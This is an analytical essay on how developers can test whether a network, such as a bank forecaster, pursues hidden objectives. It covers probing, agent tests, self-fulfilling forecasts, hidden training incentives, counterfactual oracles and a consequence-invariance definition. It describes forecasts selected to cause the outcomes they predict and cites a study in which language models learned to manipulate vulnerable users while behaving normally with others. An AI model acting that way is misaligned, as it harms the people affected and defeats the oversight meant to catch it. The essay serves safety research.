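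Leela has a separate output that estimates the chance of winning. In 97% of the failed puzzles, this estimate was higher for the position after the correct move than for the one after the move Leela chose. A researcher who had found only the look-ahead and this estimate would have wrongly predicted that Leela would play the correct move. The same could happen with a represented objective, so finding one doesn't show how far it controls the output.

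### Pursuit without a stored objective

The structural criterion can also miss systems that reliably pursue something. In a 1977 review of a book by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, Dennett described a chess programmer's complaint that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could expect to spend the game chasing that queen. The tendency came from the combined effect of instructions about other things, and nothing in the program stated it as a rule or aim. Similarly, a bank forecaster could learn hundreds of small regularities that together favour alarming forecasts, without representing alarm or readership anywhere.

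The lookup table is a more extreme case. The philosopher Ned Block proposed it in 1981 as an objection to judging intelligence by behaviour alone. His imaginary machine converses by looking up everything said so far in an enormous table and giving the reply its programmers stored there. Block thought such a machine would have no intelligence, however sensible its replies.

A similar table could list what an expert con man would do after every possible sequence of up to twenty yes-or-no observations. It would need about two million entries. A program that looked up each action in the table would act as he does without representing money or comparing options. Someone who agrees with Block that the internal process matters can fairly say that this program has no goal, but its victims would lose as much as his.

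Tables of this kind quickly become too large to build, because each further observation doubles their size. A hundred observations would take more than 10^30 entries, far more than any network has weights. A network that copes with long and varied situations must therefore compute its responses instead of storing them all. A pure lookup table is an unrealistic model of a large network, but the network could still have tendencies like the one with the queen.

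Animals may provide a real example of reaching a goal without explicitly representing it. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that mice can do this, citing research on mice whose brains tracked their progress through a task.

Fodor held that beliefs and desires require explicit representation, because he thought that they cause behaviour and that thinking is computation, which can only operate on what the system represents. He also appealed to how freely thoughts recombine. Anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can think that the cat chased the dog, and a thirsty person will open a fridge, call a waiter or walk to a well, depending on what she believes is nearby. This is easiest to explain if the mind stores the parts of thoughts separately and combines them as needed. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor replied to the chess example that the program only has to represent what it computes with,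 which includes the board but not the rule about the queen.

Dennett answered that the description is justified because it predicts the program's moves, whether or not anything inside the program corresponds to it. He also argued that a system cannot rely on explicit representation for everything it does. A stored instruction does nothing unless the system has some way of using it, and if that always took another stored instruction, the regress would never end. At some point the system must work in a certain way without a stored instruction for doing so.

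Both can be partly right. Fodor's argument is most convincing for flexible pursuit, where a system keeps finding new means to the same end. It is hard to see how a network could do that across many unfamiliar situations without representing the end somehow, though the representation may look nothing like a sentence. The argument is much weaker for a fixed tendency. A well-supported structural claim would therefore be reassuring about elaborate scheming, but much less so about a steady bias in the forecasts.

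### Other people's goals

The criterion can also err in the opposite direction, by flagging a network that is only predicting someone else's behavior. Suppose a bank's chief executive wants to avoid a takeover, and the developer asks her forecaster whether he will sell the most profitable branches. The forecast might be 0.6 if the network takes his aim into account and 0.2 if it doesn't. A researcher could decode the aim from the activations, patch it and see the forecast fall. She could then find that the same representation affects forecasts about dividends and hiring. The representation would satisfy every condition so far, even though the aim it encodes is the executive's and not the network's.

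Requiring internal search doesn't solve the problem. To predict a strong chess player, a network may need to search for good moves as the player would, then turn the result into probabilities. This is partly true of Leela, whose training adjusts its move probabilities to match how often a search program explored each move. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found therefore helps Leela predict another system's choices. Leela plays chess when someone's code plays the move it rates most probable.

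The structural claim should therefore deny that the network represents an objective and uses it to select outputs for their effects. The developer can test for this by asking about a fact that her forecast can't change, such as whether the bank made a loss last year, and varying whether the prompt says that potential buyers will read the answer. She could also use patching to strengthen the representation of the executive's aim. His aim can reasonably affect the answer a little, since it may be evidence about the state of the bank. But if it affects the answer more when the prompt mentions buyers, the network may be selecting answers that help him avoid the takeover. None of the decoding results above tests for this difference.

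### When probes find nothing

If the developer probes her network for an objective and finds none, her probe may have been too simple. On 11 × 11 grids, Arghal and colleagues got 39% accuracy with a linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, and 76% with a more flexible one. She may also have looked in the wrong place. Patching the line break in Llama-3.1-70B would suggest that the model made no use of the rhyme, when it was using the rhyme from one token earlier.

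The objectives she looked for also matter. To train an ordinary probe, she needs labelled examples of what she wants to detect, so a probe for readership won't find a bias in favour of a particular lender. Rajcic and Søgaard add that it is often unclear how narrowly to define the goal. A mouse that heads for cheese might be after that piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything yellow.

A result of zero also has a margin of error. When Ma and Rui patched groups of another kind of component in Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme switched in none of 100 completions, but they calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 4%. For a forecaster that answers a million questions, that would be 40,000 forecasts. The 4% limit may also be too low for other rhymes, because the completions came from only five pairs of prompts.

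A negative finding is much stronger evidence if the method has already found objectives that researchers planted. The developer could train some copies of her network to favour various outcomes, leave others unaltered, and ask a team that doesn't know which are which to look for the planted objectives. Suppose the team detects 80% of them and wrongly reports an objective in 5% of the unaltered copies. If she thought there was a 10% chance that her original network had such an objective, a negative result should lower this to 0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95), or about 2.3%.

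However, an objective that arose by accident may be harder to find than one planted on purpose. If the true detection rate were 30%, the chance would fall only to about 7.6%. Both figures also apply only to the kinds of objective she planted and the inputs the team used. For a tendency like the chess program's, she would have to examine the forecasts, since there is no stored objective for a probe to find.

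## Forecasts chosen for accuracy and forecasts chosen for their effects

A bank forecaster can favour alarming forecasts even if it stores no objective. A developer who wants to rule that out needs to make the causal claim that nothing selects the network's outputs for their effects. This selection could happen inside the network as it compares possible answers, during training, or after training, when someone chooses between trained versions.

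### Adapting to different effects

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a test for this kind of selection. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would set different ones if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price.

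Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. Choosing right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. If someone starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it will switch to choosing left. It will also switch if the ice gets so bad that it usually slips. But if the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese.

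Kenton and colleagues prove that experiments like these can identify every decision in a system and the objective it serves, but only under strong assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally. Trained networks often don't, so a network whose forecasts fail to adapt may simply not have learned how.

### Frozen weights

The test gives an awkward result for a network whose weights no longer change. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, a thermostat that is already installed behaves as before, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. They do count the thermostat together with its design process, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the heater. Likewise, they count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

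A developer can't show that her network has no goals by pointing out that its weights are frozen, because the same argument would apply to a network that someone had deliberately trained to cause bank runs. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, and that anyone looking for goal-directed behaviour often has to consider that process too. For the bank forecaster, this means asking whether training would have produced different forecasts if publishing them had had different effects.

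A network's behaviour can also change while its weights stay frozen. Kenton and colleagues point out that people are easy to test because an experimenter can tell them that the consequences of their actions have changed. A network that reads text is easy to test for the same reason. It may answer differently when told that depositors will see the answer than when told that the answer is for an archive. The developer should therefore vary the prompt as well as the training.

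However, adaptation alone doesn't prove that the network chooses its answers for their effects. If depositors stop reading the newspaper, a published forecast of 0.4 no longer frightens them. The bank is then less likely to fail after publication, so an honest forecaster should lower its estimate.

Accuracy also counts as an objective under this test. Kenton and colleagues analyse a common reinforcement learning design in which an "actor" chooses actions using a "critic's" estimates of the reward each will earn. Their method classifies the critic as a decision-maker whose objective is to make accurate estimates. By the same reasoning, accuracy is the objective of training any forecaster. But a forecast can become more accurate by changing to match what will happen or by influencing events to match it, and the causal claim has to exclude the second possibility.

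### Two forecasts that would both come true

Suppose a bank's depositors stay calm if the published forecast of its failure is below 0.3, and the bank then fails with probability 0.05. If the forecast is 0.3 or higher, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 0.99. Only 0.05 and 0.99 are self-consistent forecasts, meaning that they are still correct after publication. The 0.99 forecast is self-fulfilling, since publishing it helps make it true.

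The table gives the expected logarithmic loss for several possible forecasts, in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

| Published forecast | Probability of failure after publication | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.199 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.292 |
| 0.30 | 0.99 | 1.195 |
| 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.515 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.056 |

Forecasts of a 0.05 and a 0.99 chance of failure are both perfectly calibrated, but the 0.99 forecast, which ruins the bank, has by far the lowest loss because a near-certain failure is easier to predict than a probable survival. Anyone who selected forecasters by their record on live cases would choose the one that causes runs.

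Selection for live accuracy favours predictable outcomes, whether or not they are disasters, so this forecaster wouldn't be pursuing bank failures as such. Suppose the government strengthens deposit insurance, so that a bank facing a run fails with probability 0.6 instead of 0.99. The self-consistent forecasts are now 0.05, with an expected loss of 0.199, and 0.6, with an expected loss of 0.673, and selection favours the calm forecast. The preferred forecast has changed because the effects of publication have changed, as in Kenton's test.

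A network can represent how each forecast would affect the bank without choosing which one to publish. The bank's probability of failure is 0.05 if the newspaper publishes 0.05 and 0.99 if it publishes 0.99, and a network can predict both correctly without preferring either outcome. A preference is needed only when something has to choose between the forecasts. Bengio and colleagues make this distinction in training the Scientist AI. Their Predictor may be asked about the consequences of actions, including the release of its own answers, but training may not favour one Predictor over another because of the consequences of deploying it.

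### Training on past records

LawZero enforces this mainly by using a fixed dataset. Suppose the developer trains her forecaster on banks that had already failed or survived before the forecaster existed, and 5% of banks like this one failed. A forecast of 0.05 has an expected loss of 0.199, as before. But a forecast of 0.99 now has an expected loss of 4.375, because it can no longer cause the failures that would make it accurate.

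The old records may contain the effects of other people's forecasts. Most banks with alarming published forecasts will have failed, partly because the forecasts set off runs and partly because the forecasters had seen weak accounts. If a network treated its own release of a 0.9 forecast as the same sort of evidence, it would infer that the bank's accounts were weak. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the Predictor to treat a released answer as an intervention, which can change the estimated probability of later events but is not evidence about earlier ones. They suggest teaching this partly with artificial cases in which a forecast affects the outcome it predicts.

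Bengio and colleagues also suggest a way to stop errors about the future from distorting beliefs about the past. They would fit the network's explanations to the records, then hold those explanations fixed while training its predictions of later consequences. They have not yet analysed whether this satisfies the formal symmetry condition they use to define indifference to outcomes.

A fixed dataset doesn't help if training scores outputs by their predicted effects. Kenton and colleagues show this with a content recommender, which might get more clicks by pushing people towards extreme views that make them easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues had proposed rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of real clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing the user. But developers usually build such a model from past clicks, which partly reflect how earlier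 recommendations changed people. If people had reacted differently, the model would be different and so would the recommendations. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the system is then influencing its users in a goal-directed way, even if it never receives a live click during training.

Bengio and colleagues anticipate this by forbidding training signals based on predicted consequences as well as real ones. A developer who cites a fixed dataset should also say what the loss compares the forecasts with. Training is safe in this respect if the loss compares them with recorded failures, but not if it compares them with a model's estimate of reader interest.

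### Repeated retraining

Many companies retrain on live results, and the outcome depends on how they do it. Suppose a training program publishes a forecast, observes whether the bank fails, and moves the next forecast slightly towards that result. Forecasts that start at 0.2 will drift down to 0.05, because nearly all the banks survive, while forecasts that start at 0.4 will drift up to 0.99. The program never compares 0.05 with 0.99, but a manager who runs both versions and keeps the one with the lower loss will keep the one that forecasts 0.99.

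*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave a general account of predictions that affect what they predict. It calls a model performatively stable if the model is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces, so that retraining on that data would leave it unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is scored on the data its own deployment would produce. In the bank case, 0.05 and 0.99 are both stable, but only 0.99 is optimal.

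"Performative Prediction" proves that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if the loss is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to the model. For a single forecast scored by squared error, the result holds if any increase in the forecast raises the probability of failure by no more than a fixed fraction of that increase, such as nine percentage points for every ten. The bank case does not meet this condition, because the probability of failure jumps from 0.05 to 0.99 at a single threshold.

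In a milder case, the probability of failure might be 0.05 plus half the published forecast. If the first forecast is 0.4, the bank fails with probability 0.25. Retraining gives a forecast of 0.25, which lowers the probability to 0.175, and repeated retraining converges on 0.1. However, publishing 0 gives the lowest expected squared error, 0.05, compared with 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for publishing 0.1. A forecaster selected for its live score would therefore publish 0, although the bank would still fail with probability 0.05.

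This forecast happens to be good for the bank, but it is false, and the usual way of rewarding honesty has failed. Logarithmic loss and squared error are both proper scoring rules. Under such rules, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability, provided that the report can't change it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules*, proved that when the report can change the probability, the best-scoring report is generally not self-consistent. If a question has two possible outcomes and the report has limited influence, a designer can choose a scoring rule that brings the best report as close as desired to a self-consistent one. With more than two outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee this. Their simulations of a simple bank run often produced errors of more than 5 to 10%.

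Even a scoring rule that guaranteed self-consistency wouldn't make the original bank safe, since 0.99 is self-consistent too.

### Experiments on hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, used tiny artificial problems to study whether real training exploits such opportunities. The networks were very simple, but the experiments remain useful because they kept the score the same and changed only the training method.

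In one problem, a program had to predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. However, predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other exactly zero at the next step, and therefore trivial to predict. This raised the squared error by at least 0.25 at first but reduced it later. Ordinary gradient training, which responds only to the current error, kept the predictions close to zero.

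Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. Copies that made high predictions had an easier problem by the time they were compared, so they were more likely to survive. Large populations often learned to sacrifice current accuracy for later accuracy, although nobody had changed the definition of success.

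Another problem was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program played against its own previous move. Defecting always earned half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowered the next round's score by a full point. A program that always defected therefore earned −1/2 per round, while one that always cooperated earned 0. The researchers meant the training to count only the current round, so the program should have defected. It did with ordinary training, but population-based training often produced cooperation.

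Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, also failed in three of five runs, without any comparison between copies, and the program kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. A program that has been cooperating mostly receives rewards that follow earlier cooperation, so its estimates make cooperating now look better than it is. "Ordinary" training is therefore less reassuring, since a method that is supposed to ignore later effects can pick them up through a correlation.

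Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service whose recommendations changed both what readers liked and which readers stayed. Compared with ordinary training, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also shifted readers' interests faster and further. This extra shift appeared only when the recommender was more than 60% accurate, and below that level population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training. Because the researchers built the shifts into the simulation, the results aren't evidence about how much real services change their readers. They do suggest that a weak forecaster could pass a test that a better one, trained in the same way, would fail.

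The researchers tried to remove the incentive by rotating the programs among separate copies of the environment, so that when one program made the next step easier, another benefited. This mostly worked in the small problems, although in one setting programs still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It didn't work in the news simulation.

Later work found a similar problem in chatbots. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate vulnerable users, even when these made up only 2% of the total, and behaved normally with the rest. The reward depended directly on users' reactions, so the incentive was much less hidden than in Krueger's problems. The bank forecaster's developer can't support the causal claim just by saying "we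 trained it only for accuracy." She also has to report where the outcomes came from and how she chose between versions.

### Counterfactual oracles

One remedy is to score forecasts only when they can have no effect. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call a system trained this way a counterfactual oracle, where an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. A random device occasionally seals an answer before anyone reads it, and only the sealed answers are scored during training. An unread forecast can't start a bank run, so the best-scoring forecast is the probability that the bank fails when nobody sees a forecast.

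That may be the wrong number to publish. Suppose depositors are nervous enough that the bank fails with probability 0.4 if the newspaper publishes no forecast. A perfect counterfactual oracle then outputs 0.4. Because this figure is above 0.3, printing it raises the probability of failure to 0.99. The forecast starts the run even though the causal claim is true, since nothing selected the forecast for its effects.

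The method also withholds some answers from the newspaper. If the device seals one answer in a hundred, the developer needs 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored forecasts, and the newspaper receives none of those 1,000. Sealed answers must also stay secret, because a leaked answer could affect the outcome that training uses to score it. Training on old records avoids these problems, but it too favours forecasts that would be accurate if nobody read them.

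### Asking about a given answer

A forecaster that takes account of its readers needs a different question. Fornasiere and colleagues propose asking how likely the event would be if the system were to output some number q, while making clear that it may really give a different answer. The surrounding code can repeat this for many values of q. Bengio and colleagues state the condition for a self-consistent forecast as

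q = Q(y | x, do(release q)),

where "do" marks release as an intervention. For the bank, the code could try 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99, and would find that only 0.05 and 0.99 satisfy the equation.

This requires many questions instead of one, but the more serious problem is that the answers may be wrong. Fornasiere and colleagues describe evaluating such counterfactuals accurately as an open problem. The most important questions are about forecasts that nobody has published, so there are no records of their effects. Suppose a bank fails with probability 0.28 if depositors stay calm, and the network estimates that they panic once the published forecast reaches 0.3, when the true threshold is 0.25. The code will accept 0.28 as self-consistent and publish it, and the depositors will panic.

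### Choosing between consistent forecasts

When several forecasts are self-consistent, the forecaster needs a rule for choosing between them. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that the rule could ignore consequences, for instance by selecting the forecast that commits least about the future. If that means the forecast closest to even odds, the rule selects 0.05 over 0.99 and the bank probably survives. But this result depends on the numbers. If the bank would fail with probability 0.01 after a calm forecast and 0.5 after an alarming one, the same rule selects 0.5. The risk of failure is then fifty per cent instead of one per cent, even though the rule contains no preference for failure.

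Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of forecast to the Scaffold, the code around the network, and require it to follow explicit, audited criteria. These may include safety, so the code could choose the forecast with the lower predicted probability of a bank run. Like the Guardrail's threshold, this criterion expresses a preference about outcomes in a form people can read. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which outcomes count as harmful. The developer can still say that nobody chose the network's answers to the code's questions for their effects, but she can no longer say this of the published forecast.

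Sometimes no forecast is self-consistent. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision warning, which becomes false if the driver brakes in time. Similarly, a regulator might rescue any bank whose published forecast of failure is 0.30 or more. A rescued bank would then fail with probability 0.02, and a bank without a rescue with probability 0.60. In such cases, Bengio and colleagues would allow the Scaffold to publish the forecast that comes closest to being consistent. Here that is 0.30, which is 28 percentage points too high, while 0.29 would be 31 points too low. A rule based only on consistency would therefore choose the forecast that triggers the rescue because its error is three points smaller.

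## Indifference to outcomes defined as a symmetry

It is hard to rule out every process that might have selected a forecast for its effects. Bengio and colleagues try to avoid an open-ended search for such processes by defining consequence-invariance mathematically. Roughly, a Predictor has this property if it treats futures alike whenever its prior does not distinguish between them. This is the most exact version of the causal claim so far, but real networks will almost certainly not meet the definition, and it could still admit some harmful ones.

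### Preference as a broken symmetry

In the March 2026 overview, Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a preference requires a choice between a goal and plausible alternatives. If two outcomes are equivalent in everything that bears on their probability, a forecaster that prefers neither should treat them the same.

Suppose a bank will draw lots to decide whether its new branch goes to Ashby or Barton. With the ordinary logarithmic loss, the best forecast for Ashby is 0.5. If a designer doubles the weight on Ashby, as in the overview's example of a classifier with a preference, the expected loss for a forecast q becomes −ln q − 0.5 ln(1 − q). This is lowest at q = 2/3, so the best forecast now favours Ashby even though both towns have the same chance of being drawn.

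A forecaster can affect events only through its answers, so if its answers are never biased towards either of two equivalent outcomes, it has no obvious way to favour one.

The overview requires that the choice of utility function (a score for how good each outcome is) over the effects of the network's predictions make no difference to the network or to any update during training. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* informally describes a similar "consequence-blind" oracle, which chooses its prediction without considering the prediction's effects. Neither provides a way to check a forecaster against every possible utility function. The July 2026 paper replaces the utility functions with shuffles of the future.

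### Shuffling the future

In the formal paper, a world is a complete description of what happens, including the hidden random draws behind every chance event. The past consists of the training records, anything that could have caused them, and the causal laws. Everything else is the future, including the forecasts the system releases.

A shuffle matches each world with a world, so that no two worlds have the same match and none is left out. Bengio and colleagues allow a shuffle only if it meets two conditions:

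- It preserves the prior, so that any set of worlds has the same prior probability as the set it becomes.
- It fixes the past, so that matched worlds differ only in their futures.

Suppose the bank had an audit before training began, and the prior gives these probabilities to the four possible combinations.

| Audit | Branch in Ashby | Branch in Barton |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Failed | 0.2 | 0.2 |

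Swapping Ashby and Barton is an allowed shuffle, but swapping a passed audit for a failed one is not, because it changes the past. If the draw favoured Ashby by 0.4 to 0.2 after a passed audit, swapping the towns in those worlds would not be allowed either.

The towns must also be equally likely under every causal theory, because the past includes which theory is true. If Ashby is more likely under one theory and Barton under another, the swap isn't allowed, even if the two are equally likely on average.

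Most allowed shuffles are more complicated than exchanging two names, since they must preserve the logic of the whole world. But the paper's assumptions guarantee that many exist. Under the prior, future coin flips are fair and independent, so a shuffle can reverse the outcomes of any selection of them. A shuffle can also exchange self-consistent forecasts that have equal prior probability.

### Three versions of the condition

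Write σ for an allowed shuffle, and σy for the statement that y becomes after the shuffle. If σ swaps the towns and y is "the branch goes to Ashby", σy is "the branch goes to Barton". The shuffled Predictor σQ answers each question as Q would answer the shuffled question:

σQ(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

Bengio and colleagues use this to define consequence-invariance for a Predictor Q, a training objective J and a training process ν. Each condition must hold for every allowed shuffle.

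| What has the property | Condition | Effect in the branch example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Q = σQ | Both towns get the same probability |
| Training objective | J(Q) = J(σQ) | Leaning towards Ashby costs as much as leaning equally towards Barton |
| Training process | ν(σQₜ ∣ σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ ∣ Qₜ₋₁) | A step from 0.60 to 0.55 for Ashby is as likely as a step from 0.40 to 0.45 |

An objective can be invariant even when a Predictor trained on it is not. Under the ordinary logarithmic loss, a forecast that gives Ashby a probability of 2/3 has an expected loss of 0.752, and so does one that gives it 1/3, so the objective is invariant although neither forecast is. With double weight on Ashby, the two forecasts have expected losses of 0.955 and 1.301, so the objective itself is biased towards Ashby.

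### Why the posterior has the property

The Bayesian posterior, the target of LawZero's training, is always consequence-invariant. Write P₀ for the prior, D for the training data and Pₙ for the posterior. By definition, the posterior's answer to a shuffled question is

Pₙ(σy | σx) = P₀(σx and σy and D) / P₀(σx and D).

The shuffle fixes the past, which includes the data, so D and σD are the same. The top of the fraction is therefore the prior probability of the shuffled version of "x and y and D", and the bottom is that of the shuffled version of "x and D". The shuffle also preserves the prior, so both probabilities stay the same without it. What remains is

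P₀(x and y and D) / P₀(x and D) = Pₙ(y | x).

In the branch example, if the data show a passed audit, the posterior for Ashby is 0.3/0.6. The posterior for Barton is also 0.3/0.6.

The proof is short because the definition allows only changes that affect neither the prior nor the data, which together determine the posterior. The proof therefore works for any prior, so it does not show that the prior itself is neutral.

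### A walk that follows its forecasts

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the definition with a walk along the whole numbers, which can be taken to start at zero. Before each step, the system releases a forecast q of the probability that the walk will move right. The walk then moves right with probability q, except that forecasts below 1/4 count as 1/4 and those above 3/4 count as 3/4. (As printed, the paper's rule gives a rightward step with probability 1 − q, but the example needs the inequality reversed.)

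Every forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 is self-consistent, so a Predictor with a hidden preference could steer the walk without ever being wrong.

The example assumes that the prior makes all possible released forecasts equally likely. One allowed shuffle then reverses every future coin flip and replaces every released forecast q with 1 − q. This turns each walk into its mirror image, with right and left exchanged and position z becoming −z. An invariant Predictor must therefore satisfy

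Q(right | z) = Q(left | −z) = 1 − Q(right | −z).

Let b(z) = Q(right | z) − 1/2 be the Predictor's bias at position z. The equation becomes b(−z) = −b(z), so the bias must be an odd function. For example, the biases at 2 and −2 must be equal in size and opposite in direction, and the bias at 0 must be zero.

Suppose a Predictor steers towards 3, forecasting 0.75 when the walk is to the left of 3 and 0.25 when it is to the right. Its bias is +0.25 at both 2 and −2, so it isn't invariant. By the same reasoning, no invariant Predictor can steer from every position towards a single target other than zero.

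The mirror symmetry still allows a lot of steering. A Predictor could push the walk towards 3 when it is to the right of zero and towards −3 when it is to the left. Its bias is an odd function of position, and the walk is equally likely to reach either target first. If only 3 were harmful, half the walks would still reach it first and then tend to stay nearby.

Bengio and colleagues point out that steering towards zero also passes the symmetry test, because zero is its own mirror image. If the Predictor assigns a probability of 0.75 to a step towards zero whenever the walk is away from zero, the walk will eventually spend about 78% of its time at −1, 0 or 1. An unsteered walk is typically about 10 units from zero after 100 steps.

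But the full definition covers every allowed shuffle, and in this example another one closes both gaps. It reverses the coin flips and released forecasts for a single step and leaves the earlier steps unchanged. The position before that step stays the same while right and left swap, so Q(right | z) must equal Q(left | z), and both must be one half at every position. A Predictor that is invariant under all the allowed shuffles therefore can't steer this walk by releasing its direct answers.

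In a second example, the walk starts at a random place on a ring and moves around it. Bengio and colleagues argue that here too an invariant Predictor can't distinguish between starting positions, so it can't drive the walk to a particular place.

Invariance doesn't determine which forecast the surrounding code will release. If the code queries the Predictor for the probability of a rightward step after a forecast of 0.75 is released, the correct answer is 0.75, and an invariant Predictor can give it. Code that selects among such self-consistent forecasts could still steer the walk to 3.

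### Harmful forecasts that pass

A Predictor that gives the same answer to every question is invariant, since shuffling the question doesn't change the answer. A network that always answered 0.9 would therefore be invariant, but publishing its forecasts could still start a run on every bank it was asked about.

The definition also doesn't constrain forecasts of events that the past has already fixed. Suppose a law passed before training will end deposit insurance on a certain date, and nothing can now prevent this. No allowed shuffle moves the event, so a Predictor that gave it a probability of 0.1 could still be invariant. The mistake might do great damage, but only a test of accuracy would reveal it. Released forecasts count as part of the future, so the definition still covers influence exerted through them.

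Most questions that matter have outcomes that are neither equally likely nor certain. If a bank fails with probability 0.05, no allowed shuffle can exchange failure and survival, because their probabilities are unequal. A shuffle can exchange failure only with an equally likely event. Suppose a draw from 100 numbered tickets decides the outcome, and the bank fails on tickets 1 to 5. A shuffle could exchange those tickets with tickets 6 to 10, and an invariant Predictor would then have to give "the bank fails" and "the ticket is from 6 to 10" the same probability.

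But the condition compares two questions only if the Predictor can take both, and there may be no reasonably short statement that picks out tickets 6 to 10. If there isn't, that shuffle does not limit the forecast of failure. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat. They do not analyse how many symmetries map an event to separate, equally likely events that the Predictor's language can express, and the protection depends on that number.

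Another difficulty is that a harmful outcome can be its own counterpart, as zero is in the walk. Suppose fifty banks are interchangeable under the prior. An invariant Predictor then can't be biased toward the failure of one particular bank. But the symmetry doesn't prevent a bias toward "at least one bank fails", because swapping banks leaves that outcome unchanged. Similarly, symmetry under swaps of individual victims gives little protection against harms that affect everyone.

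### Dependence on the prior

The same Predictor can be consequence-invariant under one prior and not under another. In the walk, we can reverse the released forecasts only because the prior makes them all equally likely. Suppose the prior instead gave probability 1 to the system releasing forecasts that steer the walk towards 3. The posterior would then give those same forecasts, which would be correct because they bring about what they predict. By the proof above, a Predictor that matched this posterior would be consequence-invariant under the new prior, but it would not be under the original one.

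Bengio and colleagues recognise this, and conclude that any definition that the posterior always satisfies must depend on the prior. They intend the prior to be broad, with a preference only for shorter theories, and they do not address the case where someone designed it to produce harmful forecasts. A developer who claims that her network is invariant therefore has to specify the prior too, since a preference in the wrong prior could look like a belief about what the network will do.

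### Testing a network

The developer can easily look for some violations by asking for the chance that the branch goes to Ashby, then asking about Barton separately. If the network outputs 0.53 and 0.49, it isn't invariant, but this is hardly evidence of a goal. The definition requires exact equality, so any error that affects the two answers unequally violates it.

Passing the test is also inconclusive. The developer can test only the symmetries she can describe, and for each one she must show that the prior treats the outcomes alike. This is easy for a fair draw but very hard for two real banks, because their names alone may be associated with different histories. Bengio and colleagues therefore present the definition as a specification, not as a practical test of a network from the outside.

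### Requiring the symmetry only of training

They don't expect a Predictor to be invariant during training either. Its random initial weights will almost certainly give different probabilities to equivalent outcomes, and its later errors may not be symmetrical. They therefore require only the objective and the training process to be invariant.

Descriptions of the system often blur this distinction. LawZero tells the public that its Predictor has no incentive to influence what happens next, and calls this property consequence invariance. Even the formal paper elsewhere describes the Predictor as "itself consequence-invariant".

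Symmetry in the training process doesn't guarantee anything about a particular network. Suppose the developer trains 1,000 copies of her forecaster from different random weights. If 500 give Ashby 0.52 and the other 500 give it 0.48, the process may still be symmetrical, even though every copy favours one of the towns. She can truthfully say that training favoured neither Ashby nor Barton, but she can't say this about the network she is about to sell.

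Real training does not reach the posterior exactly. If it did, the finished Predictor would have the posterior's invariance, and this problem would disappear.

Symmetrical training still provides some protection against any particular bias. Suppose fifty equivalent towns are in the draw, the random starting weights favour none of them on average, and no finished network strongly favours more than one. Each town is then equally likely to be the favourite, so the chance that a finished network strongly favours Ashby is at most 1 in 50, although the chance that it strongly favours one of the fifty could still be 100%. How much this protects against a real harm again depends on how many equivalents the harm has.

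The starting weights also matter. If they tend to favour Ashby, a symmetrical training process won't necessarily remove that tendency. LawZero accounts for this separately in its bound on dangerous Predictors, and uses invariance as a reason to expect that training won't concentrate on the dangerous ones.

### The informal requirement and the formal one

Bengio and colleagues also state the requirement in words, as the rule that training must not reward or penalise a Predictor for the consequences of releasing its answers. A developer could check this by reading the training code, which is much easier than checking every allowed shuffle.

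They argue that an objective that breaks this rule by rewarding preferred outcomes also breaks the symmetry. Suppose two Predictors are equally accurate, but releasing the first one's answers tends to bring the branch to Ashby and releasing the second one's tends to bring it to Barton. An objective that rewards branches in Ashby might give the first a loss of 0.2 and the second a loss of 0.3. Swapping the towns produces a shuffled version of the first Predictor that tends to bring the branch to Barton, so its loss is 0.3, whereas an invariant objective would have kept it at 0.2.

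The argument requires that the rewarded outcome can be exchanged with an equivalent one. Bengio and colleagues argue that an equivalent outcome always exists, because the hidden coin flips make possible futures equally likely at the finest level. This makes the argument more general, but it also makes it rely on the kind of shuffle that may not correspond to any of the questions a Predictor can take. They present the result as a claim for a standard class of violations, not as a theorem.

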